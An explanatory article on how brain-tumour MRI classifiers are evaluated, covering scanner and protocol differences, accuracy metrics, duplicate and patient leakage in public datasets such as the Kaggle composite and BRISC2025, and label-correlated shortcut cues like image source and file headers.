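# Testing brain-tumour MRI classifiers across datasets and scanners, and what explanation maps can miss

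## MRI tumour classifiers, scanner differences and shortcuts

A brain-tumour MRI classifier is a program that takes an image from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan and names the tumour in it or reports that there is none. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled images. They score very highly on public data. *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery* (Aamir, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.67% accuracy on the widely used Figshare dataset, and *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) gives 95–99% as the usual range for public datasets.

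Classifiers often score lower on images from a different source than their training data. Asare trained six networks, which reached accuracies of 94.5% to 95.6% in an internal test on held-out images from the same dataset. In an external test, on a dataset that had supplied no training images, their accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. Such drops are due partly to how MRI images are produced and partly to how networks learn from them.

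### Slices, contrasts and tumours

An MRI scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the signal that returns, mostly from hydrogen in water and fat. A slice is a two-dimensional image from the three-dimensional examination, and may be axial (a horizontal cut), coronal (parallel to the face) or sagittal (a side view). *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2015) first described the Figshare images, in which slices are 6 mm thick with a 1 mm gap between them and pixels are 0.49 mm wide. Each pixel therefore averages the signal from a column of tissue about twelve times as deep as it is wide.

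The timing of the pulses determines which tissues look bright. The two most important properties are T1, the time hydrogen takes to realign with the field after a pulse, and T2, the time its sideways signal takes to fade. T1-weighted images use short timings and show fat bright and water dark, as *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains. T2-weighted images use longer timings and show water bright, which makes the swelling around a tumour easier to see. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) is a T2-weighted method that suppresses the signal from the fluid in and around the brain, so abnormal tissue next to that fluid stands out.

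For a contrast-enhanced T1 image, staff first inject an agent containing the metal gadolinium. The agent leaks into tissue where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, making those areas appear bright. Coffee, Elshiekh and Budhu (2025), in *Imaging in Neuro-oncology*, call contrast-enhanced MRI the most sensitive and reproducible way to assess brain tumours. But slow-growing gliomas may not brighten at all, so doctors rely on T2 and FLAIR images for those tumours.

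Public datasets mostly cover three types of tumour. A glioma arises from glial cells, the supporting cells of the brain. It has irregular borders and grows into the surrounding tissue. A meningioma arises from the membranes around the brain, usually presses on it from outside, and is benign in most cases. A pituitary tumour sits in the bony hollow at the base of the skull that holds the pituitary gland. It is often small but can disrupt hormone levels or press on the point where the optic nerves cross.

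The fourth label, "no tumour", can cover more than healthy brains. In the BRISC2025 dataset, described in *BRISC*, Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues (2025) also include abscesses and cysts under this label. Metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from cancers elsewhere, have no label of their own, so a four-class network must misclassify them. Coffee and colleagues describe metastases as far more common than tumours that begin in the brain.

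### Why the same brain looks different on two scanners

Hospitals scan at different field strengths, usually 1.5 or 3 tesla. A stronger field gives more signal relative to noise and lengthens T1, which changes the contrast between tissues. Manufacturers also implement the same type of sequence differently. Scans can also differ in slice position, head tilt, two- or three-dimensional acquisition, fat suppression, and the delay between contrast injection and scan (Sanvito, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023, *Standardized brain tumor imaging protocols for clinical trials*).

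The delay between injection and imaging can alone change how a tumour looks. The protocols that Sanvito and colleagues review specify taking the contrast-enhanced image 4 to 8 minutes after injection, because enhancement peaks in that window; at 3.5 minutes, 30% of the lesions in one study had not yet reached their peak. Gadolinium agents also differ in how strongly they brighten tissue at the same dose. Fat suppression affects the whole image because it darkens the skull marrow, which is otherwise the brightest part of a FLAIR image. The abnormal tissue then becomes the brightest part, so the display range stretches differently over the brain.

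Differences in how scans are acquired can affect even simple measurements. *Magnetic resonance imaging volumetry in atypical parkinsonism* cites a multicentre analysis in which brain-volume measures varied up to ten times more when scans of the same person were acquired under different conditions. Images from a single hospital can also differ. *Capturing fine-grained spatial details in brain tumor MRI via multi-module feature enhancement* describes a hospital collection from a Philips 1.5-tesla and a Siemens 3-tesla scanner. The coronal slices were 6 mm apart for gliomas and meningiomas but 2 mm apart for pituitary tumours, so slice spacing was linked to the diagnosis.

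MRI intensities also have no fixed unit. In a CT scan, a given number stands for roughly the same density on any machine. In MRI, a pixel value of 600 means nothing until one knows the scanner, the settings and the scaling. Cheng and colleagues therefore rescaled every slice by its own 1st and 99th percentiles:

$$x' = \frac{x - p_{1}}{p_{99} - p_{1}}$$

Suppose scanner A produces a slice with percentiles of 20 and 820, and a tumour pixel of 620. The rescaled value is (620 − 20)/(820 − 20) = 0.75. Scanner B works on a larger scale, with percentiles of 100 and 4,100, and records the same tumour as 3,100, which also becomes 0.75. But if the team at scanner B starts the scan too soon after the injection and the tumour reaches only 2,500, the rescaled value is 0.60. Rescaling therefore removes differences in overall scale but not differences in contrast between tissues.

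### How a network learns to name a tumour

Developers usually start with a network that has already learned general visual features from millions of other images. They replace its last layer with one that has four outputs and continue the training on labelled MRI slices. For each slice the network produces four scores $z_1,\ldots,z_4$, and the softmax function turns them into class probabilities, four positive numbers that add up to 1:

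$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, here glioma. Training uses a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The penalty here is 0.44 if the tumour is a glioma and 1.44 if it is a meningioma. Over many passes through the data, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's millions of internal weights to lower the average penalty.

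The penalty depends only on the label and the four probabilities, not on the tumour's position or on which part of the image supplied the evidence. A feature that lowers the penalty is equally useful to the procedure whether it comes from the tumour, the skull, the background or the image file.

Just before its last layer, the network reduces the whole image to a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, averages each of 512 feature maps (grids recording where a learned pattern occurs) into one number, condenses these 512 numbers to 256, and computes the four scores from those. Images that the network treats as alike have similar embeddings. An embedding can also hold information that the network was not trained to record, such as traces of the scanner.

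### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A confusion table counts how often each true class received each label. Huang and colleagues obtained this one on 995 test images from BRISC2025:

| True class | Labelled glioma | Labelled meningioma | Labelled pituitary | Labelled no tumour | All images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 249 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 253 |
| Meningioma | 4 | 274 | 5 | 20 | 303 |
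| Pituitary | 0 | 2 | 298 | 0 | 300 |
| No tumour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 139 | 139 |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the network labels correctly. The diagonal adds up to 960, so accuracy is 960/995 = 96.5%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of images in one class that the network labels correctly. For meningioma it is 274/303 = 90.4%. Specificity is the share of images outside a class that the network does not assign to it. Of the 692 images without a meningioma, the network labelled 5 as meningioma, so specificity is 687/692 = 99.3%.

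The network's most serious error, which the overall figure does not show, is labelling meningiomas as "no tumour". This accounts for 20 of its 35 mistakes, and one in eight of its "no tumour" answers is wrong. Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. The same network would score 90.4% on a test set of only similar meningiomas and 100% on a test set of only similar tumour-free images. Two datasets with different proportions of each class can therefore give different overall accuracies even if the network's accuracy on each class is the same in both.

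The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier ranks images. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image of a given class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen image of another class; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three meningiomas get meningioma probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other images get 0.45 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a meningioma and another image, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a new scanner halves all five probabilities, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the number of meningiomas above a threshold of 0.5 falls from two to none. A classifier can therefore have a good AUC on a new scanner and still fail there at its old threshold.

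### Generalisation, dataset shift and shortcuts

Generalisation is the ability of a trained network to perform well on images it has not met. An internal test measures it only for more images of the same kind. Dataset shift is a difference between the training data and the data on which someone later uses the network. If $x$ is the image and $y$ the diagnosis, the joint distribution is

$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

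and either factor can move. $P(y)$ changes when a hospital sees a different mix of tumours. $P(x \mid y)$ changes when the same tumour looks different, because of a new scanner, a later contrast injection or a different way of exporting images.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself and may not predict the label elsewhere. A classifier that relies on one still scores well when the test images come from the same collection as the training images. Testing on a different dataset or scanner can expose the shortcut. If the cue is no longer linked to the diagnosis there, the classifier loses the accuracy that depended on it.

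The tissue around a tumour can be legitimate evidence of its type rather than a shortcut. Cheng and colleagues classified tumours from brightness histograms with 71.4% accuracy using the tumour area alone, and 82.3% after widening that area by a margin of 8 pixels. The surroundings help because meningiomas tend to lie against the skull, gliomas involve white matter, and pituitary tumours lie beside the same structures in each patient. These anatomical links should hold in any hospital, whereas a link between a diagnosis and a scanner setting has no anatomical basis.

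The best-known early cases of shortcuts come from chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on images from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in about 34% of the images from one and about 1% of those from the other, so recognising the hospital helped considerably in predicting the disease. Networks could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of images. The pneumonia network trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.93 on images from those systems and 0.82 on images from a third. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 detectors used text markers and other features at the edges of the X-rays, in datasets where positive and negative images came from different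 places.

Researchers have since built on such findings to develop methods for detecting or suppressing shortcuts. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) screened 173 papers on shortcuts in medical imaging and analysed 37 in detail. The detection methods examine the model, the data or the model's uncertainty. The review found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. Asare's 2026 study is one that does both for brain tumours.

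### The public datasets

Much of the research on brain-tumour classifiers draws on a handful of public collections:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figshare | 3,064 slices from 233 patients | 1,426 glioma, 708 meningioma, 930 pituitary | Two Chinese hospitals, 2005–2010; contrast-enhanced T1 |
| SARTAJ | 3,264 | 926 glioma, 937 meningioma, 901 pituitary, 500 no tumour | Public collection by Bhuvaji and colleagues; T1, T2 and FLAIR |
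| Br35H | 3,000 | 1,500 tumour, 1,500 no tumour | Public collection from 2020 |
| Kaggle composite | 7,023 in an earlier release, 7,216 in the current one | Current release: 1,800 of each tumour, 1,816 no tumour | Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H |
| BRISC2025 | 6,000 | 1,401 glioma, 1,635 meningioma, 1,757 pituitary, 1,207 no tumour | Selected from the earlier Kaggle composite; contrast-enhanced T1 |
| BDNeuro-MRI | 5,941 | 2,191 glioma, 1,478 meningioma, 1,485 pituitary, 787 no tumour | A hospital source in Bangladesh; contrast-enhanced T1 |

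The Kaggle composite is the most widely used four-class collection. Its curator, in a description reposted as *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*, reports replacing the glioma images from SARTAJ with gliomas from Figshare after coming to suspect that the SARTAJ glioma labels were wrong. The same description gives Br35H as the source of the tumour-free images, but Br35H could not have supplied all of them in the earlier release. *PRCnet* counts 2,000 tumour-free images in that release, while Br35H has only 1,500, according to *LHW-Net*. The 500 tumour-free images that *Brain Tumor Classification in MRI Scans Using Edge Computing* lists for SARTAJ would make up the difference. Asare matched images in the current release and traced 1,620 of its 1,816 tumour-free images to Br35H and the other 196 to SARTAJ.

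Either way, most images of one class come from one source, while the tumour images come largely from elsewhere. This is class-source confounding, which also let the chest X-ray networks benefit from recognising a hospital. Researchers also have little information they could use to correct for it. Fateh and colleagues note that the collections behind BRISC2025 lack full records of scanner type, field strength and sequence settings, and they warn that networks trained on their dataset may do worse on images from a particular institution.

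The six datasets in the table are not all independent. BRISC2025 is a selection from the Kaggle composite, so testing a Kaggle-trained network on it is not an external test. The *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026) dataset page lists Epic & CSCR Hospital in Bangladesh as the source, but Asare found that 71.8% of the dataset's images were near-duplicates of Kaggle images and had to remove them before running the external test.

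## Finding duplicate images and shared patients

Overlap like that between BDNeuro-MRI and the Kaggle composite can also occur within a single dataset, between its training and test images. The first step in testing a classifier is therefore to compare every test image with the training images and, where records allow, every test patient with the training patients. Any overlap is leakage, which makes the internal test easier than a test on new patients would be.

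Different kinds of overlap need different checks:

| Shared between training and test set | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | One image under two file names | Comparing file contents or pixel values |
| A near-duplicate | One slice, resized, recompressed or mirrored | Comparing image content with some tolerance |
| A patient | An axial and a sagittal slice of the same head | Patient identifiers |
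| Adjacent slices of one scan | Two neighbouring cuts through one tumour | Scan identifiers and slice positions |

Huang and colleagues point out that BRISC2025 does not include patient, examination or slice numbers. Users can search for duplicate images, but they cannot reliably find shared patients or neighbouring slices.

Leakage lets a network memorise the right answer for a particular image or patient during training and repeat it when that image or patient reappears in the test. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) reports that each patient in the Figshare dataset has only one type of tumour. A network that recognises the shape of a patient's skull from training can therefore repeat the label it learned for that patient.

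Memorising and shortcuts both raise the internal score, but a shortcut also works on patients who were not in the training data. Removing every shared image and patient therefore takes away only the benefit of memorising. Shortcuts still work because the remaining test images come from the same sources as the training images.

### Comparing files, hashes and pixels

Exact copies can be found with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 or MD5, which turns a file into a short code. Identical files always give the same code, and changing a single byte almost certainly gives a different one. Hashing the decoded pixel values instead of the file also catches copies that differ only in format or metadata. In the Kaggle composite, Asare found 288 groups of pixel-identical images, containing 626 images in all. The SARTAJ dataset is worse. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and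 colleagues (2026) found that 88 of the 394 images in its own test folder are byte-for-byte copies of training images.

Saving an image again as a JPEG changes its pixel values slightly, and its cryptographic hash with them. Finding such near-duplicates takes a perceptual hash, a code that changes little when the image changes little. Huang and colleagues describe how the common version, pHash, works:

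1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine.
3. Keep the strengths of the 64 broadest patterns.
4. Write 1 for each strength above the median of the 64, and 0 for each of the others.

The Hamming distance between two such codes $h$ and $h'$ is the number of positions at which they differ:

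$$d_H(h,h') = \sum_{k=1}^{64} |h_k - h'_k|$$

For example, the 8-bit codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and last positions, so their distance is 2. Asare treated two images as possible near-duplicates if their codes differed in at most 6 of the 64 bits.

Large collections contain too many pairs of images to compare one by one. Majib, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, merged nine public collections totalling 77,719 images, which form about three billion pairs. They split each image's 64-bit code into four 16-bit pieces and compared only images that had at least one piece in common. They counted two images as copies if their codes differed by at most three bits. Three differing bits can change at most three of the four pieces, so this shortcut misses no pair within the limit. When copies had conflicting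 labels, the team discarded the whole group. Otherwise it kept the largest file. This left 20,794 images, about a quarter of the original number.

The last step compares the pixels of each candidate pair. Asare shrank both images to 56 × 56 pixels and computed their normalised cross-correlation (NCC):

$$\mathrm{NCC} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the first image minus that image's average, $v_i$ is the same for the second image, and each sum runs over all 3,136 pixels. The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, a four-pixel image with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 has an NCC of exactly 1 with a brighter, higher-contrast copy whose values are 30, 50, 70 and 90. Its NCC with an image that has the same values in a different order, 10, 30, 20 and 40, is only 0.8. NCC therefore depends on an image's structure but not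 on its overall brightness or contrast. Asare accepted a pair as near-duplicates if its NCC was at least 0.95.

### Why a matching hash is not enough

Brain slices from different people look alike. Most show a bright oval on a dark background, and a perceptual hash records mainly such broad features. A hash alone would have counted all 8,922 of Asare's candidate pairs as duplicates, but only 5,786, about two thirds, passed the pixel check.

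Vangala and colleagues tested duplicate detection on a control collection of children's chest X-rays. They found no duplicates between the training and test sets when they compared bytes and pixels, but a difference hash, which records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour, flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates at a common setting. Auditors who rely on hashes alone can therefore report severe leakage in a clean dataset.

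False matches do even more damage when auditors merge matched images into groups. Image A may differ from image B by 6 bits, and B from image C by another 6, while A and C differ by 12. A grouping procedure that follows every link still puts all three together, and a single false link can join two large groups. In a preliminary analysis without the pixel check, Asare found that such links had chained 1,500 training images into one group. Because a group must stay on one side of the split, only 180 images were left for validation, which developers use to choose settings. With the pixel check, the largest group had 64 images and the validation set had 1,093.

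The pixel check, NCC, compares pixels at the same position, so a mirrored, rotated or cropped copy can score low. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated both the hash and the pixel comparison for all eight ways of rotating and mirroring a square image. They also inspected a sample of 130 accepted and 40 rejected pairs by eye.

Varying the threshold can also help distinguish duplicates from images that only look alike. Vangala and colleagues, who used pixel correlation without a preliminary hash, flagged 460 test images in the Kaggle composite at a threshold of 0.98 and 432 at 0.995. If most of the matches had been lookalikes, the stricter threshold should have removed many more.

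### Keeping each patient on one side

Comparing images is a poor substitute for having patient identifiers. Huang and colleagues tested their hash on a separate dataset that had these identifiers. At a limit of 6 bits, it linked only 5.8% of slice pairs from the same patient, though 81.6% of its links were correct. Raising the limit to 10 bits increased the share of pairs found to 14.0%, but only 39.1% of the links were correct. Two slices of the same head can look too different for the hash to link them, especially if they lie far apart or in different planes.

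Where identifiers exist, the remedy is grouped splitting. The developer links any two images that are verified copies or come from the same patient, collects all linked images into groups, and then assigns whole groups to the training, validation or test set. In cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts called folds and tests on each in turn, the rule is

$$g(i) = g(j) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{fold}(i) = \text{fold}(j)$$

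where $g(i)$ is the group of image $i$. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification*, applied this rule to groups of images with similar perceptual hashes, because their four datasets came without patient identifiers. Such groups keep many lookalikes together but, given the low recall that Huang and colleagues measured, probably still separate many slices of the same patient.

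When developers enlarge a training set with altered copies of images, they must keep each copy on the same side of the training-test split as its original. The Kaggle composite contains 203 images with "aug" in the file name, all of them meningiomas, and Duong and colleagues found 103 of these in the test folder. They traced all but one of the 203 to another image in the collection.

Unless slices are grouped by patient before the split, the training and test sets will almost certainly share patients. Figshare has about 13 slices per patient. If a developer puts a random 20% of the slices in the test set, then for a test slice from a patient with 13 slices, the chance that the other 12 are all in the test set too, with none in training, is roughly $0.2^{12}$, or four in a billion. Even for a patient with three slices, the chance is only $0.2^2$, or 4%.

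Researchers have known for years that the way images are split between training and test sets affects a classifier's score. *Classification of Brain Tumors from MRI Images Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Badža and Barjaktarović, 2020) compared record-wise splitting, which assigns each image separately, with subject-wise splitting, which keeps each patient's images together. Its best result, 96.56%, came from record-wise splitting.

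Li and Oluwadare repeated the comparison on Figshare under tighter control. They trained four networks on two sets of five folds that had the same number of images of each class but treated patients differently. Balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for the classes, rose for every network when slices of one patient could cross folds:

| Network | Patients kept together | Slices split individually | Difference (points) |
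|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 |

Duplicates are an unlikely explanation, because the two researchers found no exact copies in Figshare, and no pair they screened from different patients reached an NCC of 0.95. Splitting the data by slice rather than by patient also made the networks' confidence look more trustworthy. For ResNet50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.3 points with the slice split and 3.2 points with the patient split.

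It is less clear what the networks learn from a shared patient. In a further experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and added training slices either from the test patients or from other patients with the same tumour. Slices from the test patients tended to help more, but only one of the five main statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Adding slices from more of the test patients did not consistently increase the benefit. Slices from one patient also share a scanner and its settings, so the gain could come from those rather than from recognising the person.

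The available records also limit how well grouping works. Asare could assign patient identifiers to only 1,815 of the 5,616 images in the Kaggle training folder. Asare could group the rest only by their duplicates, so slices from one patient may still have ended up in both the training and validation sets.

### Three audits of the Kaggle composite

The curator of the Kaggle composite states that the current release has no duplicates and no overlap between its training and test folders. Three audits from October and November 2026 contradict this. The composite has no patient identifiers, so the auditors matched its images to the Figshare originals and copied the identifiers from there. Vangala and colleagues checked their matching on the tumour-free images, since Figshare has none. None of the 400 tumour-free images in the test folder matched a Figshare image.

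| Audit | Rule for a copy | Test images with a copy in training, of 1,600 | Test images traced to Figshare | Of these, from a training patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues | NCC of at least 0.98 | 460 (28.8%) | 201 | 192 (95.5%) |
| Asare | Hash within 6 bits and NCC of at least 0.95 | 569 (35.6%) | 305 | 296 (97.0%) |
| Duong and colleagues | Hash within 8 bits and NCC of at least 0.95, including mirrored and rotated copies | 1,269 (79.3%) | 917 | 915 (99.8%) |

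In every audit, nearly every test patient who could be identified also appears in the training data. The audits' counts of copies differ widely, probably in large part because only Duong and colleagues looked for mirrored and rotated images. Because Asare flipped training images at random, a standard way to add variety, a network that trained on the mirror image of a test slice had probably also trained on something very close to the slice itself.

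Asare's count of 569 is therefore probably too low. Removing those images, and the test images from Figshare patients who also appear in training, left 773 images that the study calls clean, but some of these probably have mirrored copies in the training folder. By the stricter criteria of Duong and colleagues, only 87 of the 1,600 test images have neither a copy nor a known patient in training, which is too few to estimate accuracy precisely.

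Searching for copies can also expose labelling errors. Ten of Asare's verified pairs are near-identical images with different diagnoses, so at least one label in each pair must be wrong.

### How much the overlap raises accuracy

Asare's six networks scored 94.5–95.6% on the full test folder and 90.3–91.7% on the 773 clean images. The published figures for one of them, EfficientNetV2-M, also reveal its accuracy on the other 827 images:

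- On all 1,600 images it scored 95.56%, or 1,529 correct answers.
- On the 773 clean images it scored 91.33%, or 706 correct answers.
- The other 827 images therefore account for 1,529 − 706 = 823 correct answers, or 99.5%.

The network made 4 errors on the overlapping images and 67 on the clean ones. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the two groups also differ in where their images come from. At least 296 of the 827 overlapping images come from Figshare, compared with at most 9 of the 773 clean ones. EfficientNetV2-M made one error on all 305 Figshare images, but 25 on the 172 from SARTAJ, whose labels are in doubt.

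Leaving out just the Figshare images lowers its accuracy to 1,225 out of 1,295, or 94.6%, which accounts for about one point of the 4.2-point fall. Figshare images could be easy to classify because their patients also appear in training, or because the images are more uniform. These figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The errors were also mostly gliomas, which made up at least 59 of the network's 67 errors on clean images. Duong and colleagues describe 76 glioma test images from another source that their networks recognised poorly. A batch of difficult or wrongly labelled gliomas among the clean images could therefore produce much of the gap without memorisation.

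Vangala and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and got a very different result. They trained nine networks and removed from the test set the 460 copies they had found. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average. They suggest that the copied images may be no easier to classify than the others, or that 12 rounds of training with randomly altered images were too few for the networks to memorise individual scans.

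Their cleaned test set, however, still shared patients with the training set. And if 1,269 of the 1,600 test images have a copy in training, as Duong and colleagues found, then at least 809 of the 1,140 images left after cleaning still had one. The comparison was largely between two sets of leaked images, so we can learn little from it about how a network would score without leakage.

Removing test images changes the mix of easy and hard cases. Huang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training set. They first removed exact copies from BRISC2025, which left 4,955 training and 995 test images. They then removed the 1,174 training images that a perceptual hash linked to the test set.

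For comparison, the team built contaminated training sets by replacing 1,135 to 1,151 images in each screened set with images linked to the test set. Both versions had the same number of images for each combination of tumour class and viewing plane. They trained networks on both versions with five random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random choices made in training.

The contaminated version scored higher with every seed, by 2.1 to 2.8 points. The average gain was 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.2. Average accuracy with screened training data was 96.5%, so contamination reduced errors on the 995 test images from about 35 to about 9. Sensitivity for meningioma rose by 7.5 points.

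This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two groups of test images, but it does not completely isolate the effect of memorisation. BRISC2025 does not record which collection each image came from, so the team could not match the two training sets by source. The screen also used hashes without a pixel check. In another dataset, split strictly by patient, 60% of test slices still had a match in training under the same hash limit, so some of the near-duplicates flagged in BRISC2025 may be similar-looking images of different patients. The screen also finds only 5.8% of same-patient pairs, so it must have left many shared patients in both versions. The experiment therefore does not show how far accuracy would fall on new patients.

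Duong and colleagues first evaluated their networks on the Kaggle composite with folds that kept only ordinary duplicates together. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower when they also kept together mirrored or rotated copies and images from the same Figshare patient. A developer who removes only ordinary duplicates can therefore still overestimate accuracy on new patients by several points.

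## Finding cues tied to the tumour label

A dataset can still contain shortcuts after copies are removed and patients separated, but auditors can look for cues tied to the label before training a network. They list the properties other than the tumour that vary between images, record each one for every image, and compare them across the classes.

One way to measure a cue is to work out how accurate a classifier would be if it knew nothing else. For each value $v$ of the cue, such as a scanner model or an image width, the rule guesses the class $\hat{y}(v)$ that is most common among the training images with that value. Its accuracy on $N$ test images is

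$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v n_{v,\hat{y}(v)}$$

where $n_{v,y}$ is the number of test images with value $v$ and class $y$. A cue matters if $A$ is well above the score from always guessing the most common class.

The right method for finding a cue depends on where it lies. Auditors can remove a cue outside the brain by blanking or cropping the surroundings. Covering the brain would also hide the tumour, so to find a cue inside it they have to compare anatomy and position. A cue spread over the whole image remains in every patch, so they have to compare overall properties such as brightness, sharpness and noise.

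| Cue | Where it lies | How it can come to predict the label | What to compare between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, borders and text | Outside the brain | Each collection has its own export software and cropping | Margin width; brightness of the outer strip |
| Skull removal | Outside the brain | Only one collection's makers removed the skull | Share of images with bright tissue around the brain |
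| File format, size and compression | Whole image | Each collection's makers saved files with their own settings | Header fields; compression traces in the pixels |
| Contrast type and plane | Whole image | One class comes from a collection with a different mix | Counts of T1, T2 and FLAIR; counts of each plane |
| Scanner and site | Whole image, including the brain | Hospitals contribute different diagnoses | Scanner records; accuracy of a site classifier |
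| Head and brain shape | Outline of the head or brain | Collections cover people of different ages, or distort shape differently | Height, width and outline after alignment |
| Choice of slice | Inside the brain | Specialists pick slices that show the tumour | Height of the slice in the head |

### Source and class in the Kaggle composite

In composite datasets, the source of an image is the most obvious cue to check. Asare compared the hash of every image in the Kaggle composite with those of the three original datasets and assigned each image to the nearest match within 8 bits. The 1,600 test images divide as follows:

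| Class | Figshare | SARTAJ | Br35H | Unmatched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 127 | 57 | 41 | 175 | 400 |
| Meningioma | 90 | 85 | 49 | 176 | 400 |
| Pituitary | 88 | 21 | 6 | 285 | 400 |
| No tumour | 0 | 9 | 391 | 0 | 400 |

Br35H supplies 391 of the 400 tumour-free images but only 96 of the 1,200 tumour images. The rule "Br35H means no tumour" is therefore right for 391 tumour-free images and for the 1,104 tumour images from elsewhere:

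$$A = \frac{391 + 1{,}104}{1{,}600} = 93.4\%$$

Applying this rule doesn't involve looking for a tumour. Answering "tumour" every time would score 75%. In the training folder, the rule is right for 5,342 of 5,616 images (95.1%), so training would reward a network for learning it.

An image's source is much less useful for predicting the type of tumour. Based on the training folder, the best four-class rule labels each image with the most common class for its source: meningioma for Figshare, pituitary tumour for SARTAJ, no tumour for Br35H and glioma for unmatched images. It labels 677 test images correctly, or 42.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. More than half of those 677 are tumour-free images from Br35H.

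The matching is imperfect. Asare traced more tumour-free images to Br35H than that dataset contains, so some must be repeated images or false matches. Most of the 636 unmatched test images are probably mirrored or rotated copies from Figshare, because Duong and colleagues, who searched for such copies, traced 612 more test images to Figshare than Asare did. Whatever their source, none of the unmatched images is tumour-free, so the 93.4% rule classifies them correctly.

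The 96 tumour images from Br35H can help show whether a network follows the rule, because the rule misclassifies all of them. Results for two of the networks can be worked out from Asare's published figures. EfficientNetV2-M labelled all 400 tumour-free images correctly and made 38 errors on Br35H images, so all 38 errors were on tumour images. It therefore classified the tumour type correctly in only 58 of the 96 (60%), compared with 304 of 305 Figshare tumours.

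However, EfficientNetV2-M did not always follow the rule. It labelled only 23 tumours in the whole test set as tumour-free, so it must have classified at least 73 of the 96 as some kind of tumour. At least 15 of its 38 errors were confusions between tumour types, which the rule cannot explain. Br35H has no tumour-type labels, so the type labels on these images must come from another source, and some may be wrong.

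Swin-V2-S had almost the same accuracy on these images, with 56 of the 96 correct. But it labelled 50 tumours in the test set as tumour-free, so the source rule could explain all 40 of its errors on Br35H tumours. Networks with similar scores may therefore differ in how much they depend on the source.

This check needs tumour images and tumour-free images from the same source. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) deliberately made the check impossible by combining cancer slices from one breast MRI collection with cancer-free slices from another. It trained two networks on this mix, keeping each patient's images on one side of the split. Both networks labelled most images from a third collection as cancer. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is class-source confounding.

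Researchers also continue to build brain datasets in which the tumour label is partly confounded with the image source. *AUCp* (2026), a paper on choosing between abnormality detectors, uses one such dataset. Its 2,000 tumour-free slices come from Br35H and a collection by Saleh and colleagues, and its 3,266 tumour slices come from the Saleh collection and Figshare. Only the Saleh collection contains both classes, so only its images can be used to test whether a detector distinguishes tumours from healthy brains within one source.

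### What file headers reveal

A file's header, the technical information stored with the image, can identify its source even when nobody has recorded it. Vangala and colleagues built a classifier for the Kaggle composite that never sees the picture. It uses the pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and the JPEG quantisation tables, which set how coarsely the file stores fine detail. They trained a gradient-boosted tree, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and scored it on the official test set:

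| Input | Tumour or no tumour | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| File properties | 95.9% | 65.2% |
| File properties and overall brightness | 96.6% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-50 on the images | 96.7% | 87.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T on the images | 98.9% | 95.0% |

All figures are balanced accuracies. On the same measure, the Br35H rule scores 94.9%, the average of 97.8% for tumour-free images and 92.0% for images with tumours. The file properties therefore separate the two classes about as well as knowing whether an image came from Br35H does.

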